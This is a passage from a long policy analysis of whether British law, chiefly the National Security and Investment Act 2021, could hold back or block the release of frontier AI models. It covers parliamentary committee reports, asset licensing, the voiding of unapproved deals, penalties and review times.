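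The approval requirement would work much like the suspensive effect in the Act, since the developer would have to wait for a decision. But it would apply to many more cases. A police force buying face-recognition software might need approval even if the underlying model was years old. It is less clear how the scheme would treat a new frontier model, which can be used for low-risk tasks such as planning a party and high-risk ones such as profiling a prisoner. The committee referred to higher-risk models as well as systems, so Parliament could require approval for frontier models. If Parliament defined risk by use instead, a developer might release a general-purpose model without approval and leave its customers to seek approval for their uses of it.

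The medicines comparison has a similar problem. A company asks for approval to sell a drug for particular conditions and doses, and the drug stays the same afterwards. A model has no such list of uses, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Still, these differences don't affect Chakrabarti's main point, which is that drug companies have to produce evidence of safety before they sell and AI developers in Britain do not.

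The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached some of the same conclusions from evidence about the developers. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee published its report on 18 November.

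They found ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Among these gaps, the law provides no power to examine a model or to stop it, does not require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, and does not require anyone to verify their safety claims independently. The powers to examine and to stop a model depend on each other. A minister who could stop a model but not examine it would have to rely on what the developer chose to show, and examining models would achieve little if the developer could ignore the results.

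The committee listed "irreversible release" separately from the power to stop. This makes sense because a late order can still have some effect on a hosted model but very little on published weights. The MPs were especially concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A law that reflected this difference might let most hosted models launch during a review but make every powerful open-weight model wait.

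The committee's best argument for legal powers is that voluntary testing, which works well when the testers and the developer agree, does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The public most needs protection in those cases. The launch of Fable and Mythos, as the peer described it in June, would be an example.

The two committees differ, though, on who should decide. The human rights committee wanted an independent regulator, while the business committee wanted the government to make the decisions about acceptable risk. On the choice between a minister and a regulator, the business committee is arguably closer to the Act than to the human rights committee. It also proposed targeted laws and regulations and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would not necessarily delay any release, since a developer could launch when it liked and answer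 for the consequences later.

### The case against a British hold

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said on the BBC on 6 December that he rejected a new AI law. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds did not want to make independent testing before release a legal duty and thought that doing so would be counter-productive. He saw a danger that Britain would legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

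The argument rests on the fact that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, which Reynolds stressed, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). If Britain imposed a hold, an American company could launch everywhere else and leave Britain out. British firms would then fall behind their competitors, and British security teams would lack the best tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Foreign criminals could still use the model to attack British targets. This is the point of Reynolds's remark, in Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

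Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Developers might stop cooperating if the government could block their launches, and ministers would then know less about new models than they do now.

Reynolds was not claiming that the models are safe. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) noted that officials were warning of serious risks at the time. A week earlier the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had read MPs a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham proposed four principles for governments to discuss as Britain takes over the G20 presidency: humans should stay in control of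 AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should be a force for good.

The government wants to secure independent checks through agreement between countries. This has an advantage over a British hold, because a developer would gain little by avoiding any one country if the United States, China and Britain all required testing. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had also called for testing before release to become the norm. It is less clear what would happen before such an agreement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were worried too and had said that intervention was needed.

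The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Prime Minister, made a narrower argument in September 2024, when the government still planned to legislate. Ministers had promised in the King's Speech that July to seek laws placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The institute responded with a joint paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). It argued that Parliament should make AISI an independent technical body with no regulatory powers, because becoming a regulator would undermine the trust AISI relied on. The paper cited the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

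This is a good reason for AISI not to make the decision itself, which is what the peer asked for in June, but a weaker reason for having no hold at all. A minister could decide on AISI's advice, much as ministers decide on deals after the Investment Security Unit has examined them. Some developers might become more guarded anyway, because they would know that AISI's findings went to the minister. The Tony Blair Institute itself favoured binding requirements for well-resourced developers. It thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary, and mentioned interim powers for ministers as one possibility.

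Other parts of the paper depended on what models could do in 2024. The institute argued then that frontier models posed limited risks to cyber security and biosecurity, so restrictive rules were not justified on those grounds. Constantin reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. This result removes one of the paper's reasons for restraint, though it does not contradict the institute, which had expected capabilities to grow and wanted the government to prepare. The argument about trust has lasted better, since officials were still worrying about AISI's access more than two years later.

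### Where they disagree

Part of the dispute is about which event the law should control. Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted to act on an emergency in a data centre. The human rights committee would control when someone provides or deploys a system, and would also forbid developing the most dangerous systems. A hold on release would come between these. It would come too late to prevent an accident during training, and it would not catch a harmful use that nobody had foreseen at launch.

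The sanctions differ accordingly. Cutting off electricity works only on computers in Britain, but it doesn't require the owner's cooperation. Fines and orders to leave the market work on companies that want to sell in Britain. None of these sanctions would do much about an anonymous group that publishes model weights on a foreign website.

They also need different amounts of time. An emergency power is useful only if ministers can use it within hours, and the American order to Anthropic reportedly took effect in less than two hours. Regulators usually take months to approve a medicine. The Act allows both, since a minister can freeze a deal on the day of the call-in and then spend months examining it.

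The harms the law addressed would determine how many models it covered. A program that marks down job applicants because of their race does serious harm without threatening national security. The human rights committee would want someone to examine it before release, but Sobel's clause would never apply to it. The Tony Blair Institute cautioned in 2024 against treating a frontier AI law purely as a matter of national security. A narrower law would, however, be much easier for a small team of officials to run.

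Even if Parliament does nothing, someone still has to decide whether a model is released in Britain. Under Reynolds's approach the developer decides, unless the American government steps in as it did in June. This weakens the complaint that a British minister would be too political or a British regulator too cautious, since the people who decide at present do not answer to the British public. It also matters which minister holds the power. The Investment Security Unit now belongs to Reynolds's department, so a law that extended the unit's work to AI models might have given the decision to a minister who thought Britain should not be making it.

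Finally, they disagree about whether foreign developers would comply. Reynolds and the business committee both accept that most leading developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Reynolds thinks they might withhold their models if Britain legislated. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which assumes that companies would rather meet those terms than lose British customers. If Reynolds is right about the large American companies, a hold would mostly keep hosted models away from British users, however well Parliament designed it. Even if Byrne is right and a hold could delay those models in Britain, developers who publish open weights from abroad and sell nothing in Britain would have little reason to wait.

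## Does the Act already cover the release of a model?

Everyone in this argument assumed that ministers have no power to stop a release today, and on any natural reading of the National Security and Investment Act, they were right about public releases. But the Act covers transfers of software as well as sales of companies, so ministers can already block some private transfers of a model. A few phrases in the Act are also so broad that a determined minister might try to use them against a public release.

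### What it means for AI to be on the list

The regulations in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) list the sensitive sectors. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data using processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. All of this must be "with a view to achieving a specific objective". Cognitive abilities include reasoning, communication, planning and problem solving. A large language model fits this definition well enough, although "a specific objective" is an odd way to describe the purpose of a system that people use for many different tasks.

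A company falls within the sector only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A firm whose cameras track shoppers around a store probably qualifies. A laboratory that builds a general chatbot could argue that it has none of these purposes, but a frontier developer would struggle to argue this if it also worked on finding and fixing security flaws.

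These purposes are a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The schedule defines cyber security as protecting networks and their users, so a model's ability to attack networks would not by itself bring its developer within the sector. Nor would the ability to design pathogens, although the separate synthetic biology schedule might cover a company that worked in that field.

The Act places no extra duties on a company in the sector when it launches a product. Section 6 uses the sector description only to identify the companies whose buyers must notify the government. If nobody is buying the company, the Act does not restrict what it trains, sells or publishes.

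### The 2026 revision

Businesses complained that the AI definition covered a lot of activity with no bearing on national security. In July 2025 the government proposed a new definition in a consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). The government was receiving notifications about companies that licensed somebody else's AI without developing it. It estimated that excluding them would take up to 50 businesses out of the sector and reduce notifications by up to ten a year.

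The draft replaces the list of purposes with two conditions, and a company that meets either one falls within the sector. Condition A covers a company that develops, produces or modifies products using an AI system, if the system is not available to consumers or if the company intends to create a system, change what it can do or make it compute faster. Condition B covers companies that test AI systems for safety, security, disinformation or dangerous capabilities. A private firm doing similar work to AISI would therefore need approval for a new owner.

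The government announced its decision on 12 March 2026 in its response to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Some of the 25 responses on AI had said that the draft was still too broad and would cover routine business. The government agreed to exclude companies that use AI for ordinary business tasks or license it from others, along with certain routine modifications and tests. Condition A would cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. According to *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, removing "off-the-shelf" AI would let officials concentrate on firms that develop or modify advanced AI.

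This brings the sector closer to the companies that a hold would affect, but still wouldn't separate a frontier developer from a start-up improving a small model. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government's planned changes did not include one. A hold would need a threshold like this, because otherwise every minor improvement to every model would have to wait for approval.

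Under Condition A of the draft, a company is also less likely to fall within the sector for working with an AI system that consumers can already get. This makes sense for takeovers, because a hostile buyer gains little by purchasing a company for a tool that anyone can subscribe to. A hold would treat public availability in the opposite way, because making a dangerous model available to everyone creates the risk.

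Ministers said in March that they would put the new regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026. The regulations were still pending when RUSI published its commentary in September, and the official revised text of Schedule 3 still has the 2021 wording. The old definition and its list of purposes therefore still appear to be law.

### Software as an asset

The better argument that the Act covers releases rests on its rules on assets, which apply in every sector, not only AI. Under section 7 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a qualifying asset can be land, a physical object, or "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act's examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights aren't among the examples, but they are information, and developers spend large sums producing them. The asset also needs a link to the UK, which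 a British developer's own research would provide.

Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset when they acquire a right or interest relating to it that lets them use the asset or direct how others use it. A right or interest that lets them do either to a greater extent than before also counts. Using an asset includes exploiting, altering, disposing of or destroying it.

This is much looser than the everyday meaning of control. There is no threshold like the 25% for shares, and the person need not own the asset or be the only one allowed to use it. How far the definition extends depends on what the developer hands over. Suppose a British company has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and could offer it through different kinds of deal.

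### Selling the developer

An investor who buys more than 25% of the company must notify the government if the company's work falls within Schedule 3. If the investor instead buys only the weights, the code and the computers, the minister could still call in the deal, but the investor would have no duty to report it.

A sale might even give the minister some say over a later release. If the current owners have kept the weights private and the buyer intends to publish them, the change of ownership would create the risk, and the minister could allow the sale on condition that the weights stay private. The minister would have little basis for that condition if the current owners were already planning to publish, because the sale would not change the risk.

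### Licensing the weights to one company

Suppose the developer keeps the model but gives another company a copy of the weights and a licence to run and modify them. This clearly falls within section 9, because the licensee has acquired a right and can use the asset as a result. That would be true even if ten other companies had the same licence. Section 9 also covers a licensee that previously used the model only through a hosted service, because it can now use the model to a greater extent.

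Ministers have already used the Act to block a technology licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to license the intellectual property in its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology, which can help autonomous robots navigate difficult terrain, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. The licence would have let the company "develop, test and verify, manufacture, use, and sell" products based on the technology. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) records that granting the licence was a trigger event under section 9(1). The order, made on 20 July 2022, stopped the company from acquiring the intellectual property.

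The minister's short published reasons were that the technology had both civilian and military applications, that someone could use it to build capabilities that might endanger national security, and that the risk would arise when the technology passed to the Chinese company. Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022) quotes a funding proposal in which the researchers themselves predicted civilian and military uses in reconnaissance and search and rescue. The minister's reasons included no evidence that the company planned to build a weapon. A minister could say much the same about the weights of a model that can attack networks.

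This was the first transaction that ministers blocked under the Act, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). The parties did not have to notify the government, because the company was acquiring an asset. Alston & Bird report that the university told the Financial Times it had referred the agreement to the government voluntarily. The case shows that ministers can stop a licence once they know about it, but it gives less assurance that they would learn of one the parties preferred not to disclose.

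Ministers later relaxed the order a little. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) records that, from 9 January 2023, the university could share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. The variation also clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees. It isn't clear from the notice who might receive the technology. The change shows that an order can give a minister continuing control over what an owner does with its own invention. But the minister gained that control because one identified company was about to acquire the technology, and inventing it would not have been enough to trigger the Act.

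### Offering a hosted service to the public

A customer of a hosted service gets an account and a set of terms, and the weights stay on the developer's computers. On a literal reading of section 9, the customer could still gain control of the model, because they have a contractual right that relates to the model and enables them to use it.

The trouble with this reading is how much else it would cover. A dentist who subscribed to appointment software would gain control of a qualifying asset, and ministers could in principle call in the subscription. It is more natural to say that the customer is buying a service, which the developer provides using its own asset. An ordinary subscriber can't alter the weights, dispose of them or destroy them. (Some developers let business customers train a customised version of a hosted model, which comes closer to altering the asset.)

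Many users would be exempt in any case. Under section 11, an individual does not gain control of an asset by acquiring it for purposes "wholly or mainly outside the individual's trade, business or craft". This exempts someone who asks the model for recipes, but not a consultant who uses it to write reports for clients.

This exemption gives the literal reading weak support. Parliament would have had little reason to exempt consumers if everyday purchases could never count as control, but the exemption also applies to physical goods. Someone who buys a drone gains control of it, so Parliament had reason to include the exemption whatever it thought about software subscriptions.

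If a court did accept the literal reading, ministers would gain a power over particular customers. They might call in a subscription by a company that worked for a hostile army and order the developer to refuse it, but everyone else could still use the model on launch day.

Ministers might find the Act easier to use if the developer launched through a cloud company that ran its own copy of the weights. The developer would then be licensing the model to one named company, as with the Manchester licence, and the minister could call in the licence before the launch. But the risk would have to come from the cloud company's control of the model, and ministers would mostly be worried about what the public did with it. The developer could also avoid a call-in by running the service on its own computers.

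### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads published weights gets a copy of the asset itself, and the licence usually lets them run and alter it, often with fewer restrictions than a commercial licensee would accept. A company that downloads the model therefore appears to gain control under section 9, and the case for this is stronger than for a hosted service. The company's legal position is similar to that of Beijing Infinite Vision, although the company did not have to negotiate its licence.

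The consumer exemption causes more trouble here. It covers an individual who downloads the weights as a hobby. It would also seem to cover one who wanted them to plan an attack, unless attacking people was that person's trade. The purpose of the exemption was presumably to keep ministers out of people's shopping, and it works badly when an ordinary individual can download something dangerous. (It does not apply to items on certain export-control lists. If ministers added the weights of some models to those lists, personal downloads of those models could count too.)

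The definition also depends on the downloader acquiring a right. A thief who copies the weights from the developer's computers acquires no right to use them, so the theft is not a trigger event, however dangerous the thief is. The same is true of someone who downloads a leaked copy.

A developer gains no control by publishing a model's weights, because it already has them. Publication gives control to other people, so a minister who wanted to use the Act would have to treat the release as an acquisition by those people.

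### Calling in a launch

It could be argued that the Act already covers the release of a model, because ministers can call in a deal that has yet to happen. Suppose the security services know that a laboratory working for a foreign army downloads every important open-weight model within hours of its publication. The minister could name the laboratory as the acquirer, call in its expected download and make an interim order forbidding the developer to publish. In practice this would hold back the release for everyone, since the developer cannot publish a file openly and keep it from one laboratory.

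Section 1 requires the call-in notice to go to the acquirer, so the minister would need to identify one, such as this laboratory. A general fear about what unknown people might do with the model would not be enough. The more clearly the case rested on one laboratory, the harder it would be to justify keeping the model from everyone else.

The developer could also defeat the argument by changing its licence. If the licence excluded the laboratory, the laboratory would acquire no right to use the weights, and its download would no longer be a trigger event. The laboratory could still download the weights, so the change would remove the minister's power to act without making anyone safer.

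A court might well reject the argument before it got that far. The Act's opening words describe a law about risks "arising from the acquisition of control over certain types of entities and assets". Parliament would be unlikely to also give ministers control over publication without mentioning it, and judges tend to want clear words before accepting that a minister can stop people from publishing.

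Ministers do not seem to think they have this power either. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. The government then sought powers over AI developers through a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the one Smith criticised. It would have needed that clause less if it could already call in a model's release under the Act.

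The Act clearly covers the sale of a developer and the licensing of weights to a named company. Read fairly literally, it also covers a company's download of published weights, but ministers would have to stretch the Act a long way to use that to stop publication. Treating an ordinary subscription to a hosted model as control would itself stretch the Act.

### Why buyers of assets need not notify

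Leaving assets out of the duty to notify is partly the government's choice, because section 6 lets ministers add specified kinds of asset by regulation. They have probably not done so because asset deals are so common. Businesses license software and buy equipment every day, while few buy a quarter of another company in a given year. Even a narrow duty covering software could give officials many more notifications to review.

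Companies would also find it hard to know when the duty applied. An investor can work out whether its stake has passed 25%, but it is much harder to tell when a licensee has become able to use software "to a greater extent" than before. A company that guessed wrong could face criminal penalties.

Model weights might be a good exception. Ministers could make regulations requiring a company to notify them before it took a licence to the weights of a model above some threshold of computing power or ability. They could exempt low-risk licensees, since section 6 allows exemptions based on the characteristics of the acquirer. There would probably be few such deals each year, and ministers would no longer depend on someone volunteering the information, as the University of Manchester did.

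The same regulations would not work for open-weight releases. The Act puts the duty to notify on whoever acquires the asset, so each company that downloaded the model would have to apply and wait, while the developer that published it would have no duty. Ministers could extend this to hobbyists, because section 11 lets them remove particular assets from the consumer exemption. A popular model could then produce more notifications in a day than the Investment Security Unit reviews in a year. A workable hold would have to put the duty on the developer, which would almost certainly take a new Act of Parliament.

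## Would voiding work against a release?

A new Act that put the duty on developers would need a sanction for those that released a model without waiting. The main sanction for buyers is section 13 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which makes an unapproved deal void. This happens automatically, without an official having to discover the deal or a court having to rule on it.

### Why buyers wait

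If a fund pays £50 million for 30% of an AI developer without notifying the government, then in British law it has not acquired the shares. Its votes may not count, and it cannot pass good title to anyone else. Waiting for clearance would have delayed the purchase by weeks, or months at worst, but going ahead without it puts the whole £50 million at risk.

Other people in the deal have their own reasons to make the fund wait for approval, so the government gets some policing without paying for it. A bank that lends money against the shares has no security if the fund doesn't own them. The seller does not want to argue later about whether it must return the price. The lawyers could face a negligence claim, so they check the list of sectors and make approval a condition of the contract. The law firm Katten points out that a bank that enforces its security over shares may itself gain control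 of the company, so lenders also have to watch their own position.

A void acquisition also does not become valid over time. If the fund tries to sell its stake eight years later, the next buyer's lawyers will ask to see the approval.

One weakness of the rule is that section 13 does not set out how to undo a void deal. If the fund has received dividends or used its votes to appoint a director, the parties have to work out the consequences under the general law.

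Voiding is also a rule of British law, which a foreign court might not apply to shares in a foreign company. Suppose the developer is registered in Delaware but falls within the Act because of its research office in London. An English court would treat the fund's purchase as void. A Delaware court would apply Delaware law, and might well find that the fund owns the shares and can vote them. The minister would then have to rely on penalties and orders, although a cautious buyer would still want a title that nobody could dispute in either country.

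### Repairing a void deal

Permanently voiding every unapproved deal would be very harsh on people who had made a mistake, so sections 15 to 17 let the minister validate a deal afterwards. The minister can start this process without an application. Under section 15, a minister who becomes aware of an unapproved notifiable acquisition has six months either to call it in or to give a validation notice.

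Under section 16, "any person materially affected" by the deal being void may apply for validation without waiting for the minister to find out. That could include the buyer, the seller, a lender or the company itself. The minister accepts or rejects the application much as for an ordinary notification. Acceptance starts the usual review period of 30 working days, by the end of which the minister must validate the deal or call it in. The minister can ignore a repeat application if nothing material has changed since the last one.

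If the minister calls the deal in, it goes through the usual assessment. A final notification clearing it must come with a validation notice. If the minister makes a final order instead, section 17 validates only the part of the deal that complies with the order. For example, if the order let the fund keep 20% of the developer but not the other 10%, the fund would have good title to the 20%, and the purchase of the rest would stay void.

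Once the minister validates a deal, the law treats it as if the buyer had completed it with approval, so votes and dividends that were in doubt are safe again. But a buyer who completed without approval and without a reasonable excuse has still committed an offence under section 32.

The government received 42 validation applications in 2025–26, down from 55 the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) gives 44, but 42 fits the published total of 1,324 notifications. Buyers submitted 1,135 mandatory notices on time, so about one in 28 of the notifiable deals reported that year was reported late.

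Most of these were probably accidents. Someone deliberately hiding a purchase from the government would be unlikely to apply for approval, and the duty is easy to miss when a buyer acquires a company indirectly or a group transfers a subsidiary internally. Clifford Chance attributed the fall in applications to growing familiarity with the rules. The figures don't include void deals that nobody has noticed, or that buyers have noticed but not reported.

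A few of the late deals did raise concerns, as two of the nine final orders in 2025–26 arose from validation applications. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) adds three orders on deals that nobody had notified, and takes the total of five as a sign that parties who fail to prepare early may start at a disadvantage. That may be so, but ministers call in an unnotified deal only when something about it already worries them, so a larger share of those deals would probably end in an order anyway.

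### Penalties

The Act also has conventional penalties. A court can imprison offenders, or the minister can impose a fine without going to court. Part 3 sets the following maximums.

| Offence | Longest prison sentence | Largest fixed penalty for a business | Largest daily penalty for a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a notifiable acquisition without approval | 5 years | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
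| Breaching an interim or final order | 5 years | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £200,000 or 0.1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Failing to comply with an information or attendance notice | 2 years | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information | 2 years | £30,000 | None |

Directors and other senior officers are also guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Before imposing a fine, the minister must be satisfied of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal court must. Nobody can receive both a fine from the minister and a criminal punishment for the same offence.

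Ministers have been very reluctant to use these powers. White & Case report that, as of the July 2026 annual report, no minister had ever imposed a penalty for failing to notify a deal. Officials identified 42 potential offences in 2025–26 and asked the parties for assurances that they had taken steps to prevent another. (The match with the 42 applications may be a coincidence, since the previous year had 55 applications and 60 potential offences.) Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, wonder how long it will be before the government penalises someone to deter others.

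This leniency makes sense if most breaches are honest mistakes, but it could also weaken the deterrent. When Parliament was considering the Bill, the minister Nadhim Zahawi warned that this could happen if hostile actors noticed a gap in enforcement (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 32* (2020)). The law firm Kingsley Napley later suggested that a declaration that prosecutions would be "very rare indeed" might give such actors confidence.

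Still, buyers notify in large numbers, and the absence of fines suggests that they do so largely to get good title. The threat of prison must also influence directors, and nobody can measure the two effects separately. But if the risk of voiding is the main reason buyers notify, a version of the Act for AI releases that left voiding out would rely on sanctions that ministers have hardly tested.

### Newport Wafer Fab

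Ministers can also reverse a deal that was valid when the buyer completed it. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker controlled by the Chinese group Wingtech, already owned 14% of Newport Wafer Fab, the UK's largest chip factory, and bought the other 86% on 5 July 2021. The Act was not yet in force, so Nexperia had no duty to notify and the purchase was not void. But the Act lets ministers review deals from November 2020 onwards, and Nexperia was the first buyer they forced to sell a company under that power, according to Arnold & Porter (2022).

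The minister called in the deal in May 2022. Nexperia (2022) objected that two earlier government reviews had cleared the deal, and said it had learned of the call-in from the media. On 16 November 2022 the minister ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, within a set period and by a set process. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy gave two reasons in its notice. First, the site might go back to making compound semiconductors, which use materials other than plain silicon, and the resulting technology and know-how could undermine British capabilities. Second, the site could give access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of South Wales chip firms, and its links with those firms might keep the cluster out of future national security projects.

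An owner ordered to sell still has to find a buyer. Nexperia went to court to challenge the order to sell Newport Wafer Fab, and the case was still pending in autumn 2023, when a minister told the Lords that the Investment Security Unit was monitoring compliance (Parallel Parliament). The factory had employed about 500 people, and in September 2023 it proposed cutting about 100 of them (Silicon UK, *UK Approves Newport Wafer Fab Sale To US Vishay Intertechnology*). In November, Nexperia agreed to sell the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million. It still called the order "wrongful" and said the site needed clarity to avoid further losses (Nexperia).

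The resale was also a change of control, so the government had to examine it. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024) records that ministers allowed it on condition that Vishay told them before letting any third party use the site. Nexperia (2024) announced the closing of the sale on 6 March 2024, almost 16 months after the order and 32 months after the original purchase.

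A similar case has taken longer. Chinese investors bought 80.2% of FTDI, a British chip designer, in December 2021. Ministers ordered them to sell in November 2024, and the High Court upheld the order in July 2025 (Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions* (2025)). In July 2026 the government published a final order on another company's purchase of an 80.2% stake in FTDI, apparently the same stake (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026)).

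The Newport order was slow, but it did lead to the factory changing owners. It applied to a single factory that had a known owner and stayed in Newport throughout. The order was also partly about know-how, and a sale could not remove anything Nexperia's engineers had learned there in the meantime. There is no public evidence that they passed on anything sensitive.

### Cancelling the contracts

A developer still owns a model after releasing it, so there is no transfer of title for Parliament to void. The nearest equivalents would be the developer's contracts with its customers, or the licence that comes with published weights.

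Voiding a contract could hurt the customer more than the developer that broke the law. Suppose a developer launches a hosted model without clearance, and a hospital pays a year in advance to use it for summarising patients' notes. If the law made the contract void for both sides, the hospital could not insist on the service it had paid for and might have to sue to get its money back. The developer would lose the right to chase unpaid bills, which matters little to a company that takes payment up front.

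Parliament could avoid this by making the contract unenforceable only against the customer. British financial law already works this way. Someone who makes an agreement with an unauthorised financial firm can generally refuse to perform it and recover their money. With a similar rule, the hospital could leave and claim a refund, or stay if the authority later cleared the model. The developer could not count on keeping any of its British revenue from the launch.

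Private parties might then police developers in some of the ways they police buyers. A bank's lawyers would not let it build its customer service on a model whose supplier might have to repay everything and withdraw the model. They would ask for proof of clearance, which would give developers that wanted large customers a reason to get it. People using a free chatbot would not ask for proof, and a developer that wanted publicity or users more than revenue could do without large contracts for a while.

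Cancelling the licence would achieve much less for open weights. Everyone who had downloaded the model would lose the developer's permission to use it. The developer would have the best claim against them, but it published the weights so that people could use them and would not want to sue. A careful company might delete its copy, but losing permission would not deter a criminal.

### What a late order can still do

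A hosted model can at least go offline, as two of Anthropic's did after the American order in June. Withdrawal does not undo what has already happened, so someone who used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network still knows about it. But nobody can use the model to find another flaw while it is offline, and the authority can examine it and let it return later with better safeguards.

Once a model's weights are published, the first copy made outside the developer's control may make the release permanent. Whoever has it can pass it on, store it offline or put it back on the internet under another name. Others can retrain it, so that later versions no longer match the original file. An order to take down the download page would slow the spread and might be worth making in the first few minutes, but the authority could never be sure it had found every copy. Newport Wafer Fab had one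 owner, whom a minister could order to sell, whereas a popular open-weight model may have thousands of holders, most of whom will be unknown.

Retrospective validation would also work differently for hosted models and public weights. A developer might release a model in good faith and then discover that its abilities put it above the legal threshold. If the model is hosted, the developer could suspend it, apply for approval and restore it once approved. If the weights are public, approval would settle the developer's legal position, but refusal would not make the model any less available.

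### Fines, injunctions and cloud hosts

The Act already contains fines that Parliament could apply to releases with little change. For a developer with worldwide turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine of 5% would be £1 billion. Voiding an acquisition takes away what the buyer paid for, but a fine would leave the developer with whatever it gained by launching. A company several months ahead of its rivals might decide that the lead was worth £1 billion. Prison is harder to treat as a business expense, so directors' personal liability could matter more for releases than it does for purchases.

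Daily penalties suit hosted models, because the developer can stop the penalty by withdrawing the model. At 0.1% of turnover, the same developer would pay up to £20 million a day. The Act currently applies daily penalties to breaches of orders and of information or attendance notices, but not to completing an acquisition without approval. A law on releases would therefore have to extend them to unapproved releases or have the authority make an order first. Daily penalties make less sense for published weights, since the developer may have no way to remedy the breach. Fines would also have little effect on a small group with no money, although the £10 million maximum applies to individuals too.

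An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can grant one urgently before a launch. Section 48 lets the minister seek one to enforce an interim order, a final order or a demand for information, even against someone outside the UK. It does not list the basic duty to wait for approval. If a hold copied this wording, an authority that heard of an unlawful launch planned for the next morning would have to call in the model and make an interim order before going to court. Letting the authority seek an injunction to enforce the duty itself would be simpler. Either way, an injunction helps only if the authority hears of the launch in time.

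Duties on cloud companies would be mostly new. An order under the Act can bind people other than the buyer, as the Newport order bound the factory's own company. A similar power could let an authority tell a cloud host to stop running a particular model, but the Act places no general duty on hosts to check whether their customers have approval. Mitchell and colleagues note that the government plans to bring some cloud providers into the Act's data infrastructure sector, but that would affect prospective buyers of those providers, not the software they run.

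A new law could forbid cloud companies from offering a listed model to British customers until they had seen proof of clearance. Much like a bank lending against shares, they would then have their own reason to ask for that proof. This would work best where an independent cloud company sells access to another company's model. It would add little where the developer runs the model on its own computers, since the hold would already bind the developer.

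Websites that distribute open-weight models could have a similar duty to refuse uploads that lack clearance. Most people get these models from a few well-known sites, so the duty would stop many ordinary downloads and might catch a careless release before it spread. A developer determined to publish could still use file-sharing networks, where no single company can block the file.

Under the Act a buyer can notify shortly before completion, because the deal is void if it completes without approval. That remedy would not work once weights are published, so a developer of open-weight models would need to notify earlier, perhaps after it finished training a model above the threshold and before it gave the weights to anyone outside the company. The authority could then make an interim order while only the developer held the weights.

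## Do the Act's review periods suit the pace of AI releases?

If developers had to notify the government before launching a model, the length of the review would determine how long the launch was delayed. Under the Act, the first screen can take six weeks and a full examination 21 weeks. That may be tolerable for a company acquisition, but AI developers sometimes release several models in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complains that governments move slowly and compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Some parts of the Investment Security Unit's procedure have coped with growing demand much better than others.

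### The record in 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 46% more than two years earlier, according to Clifford Chance. Most were mandatory, 147 were voluntary, and the rest were late applications to validate deals. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals during the year. They had presumably rejected the other notifications or not yet finished with them.

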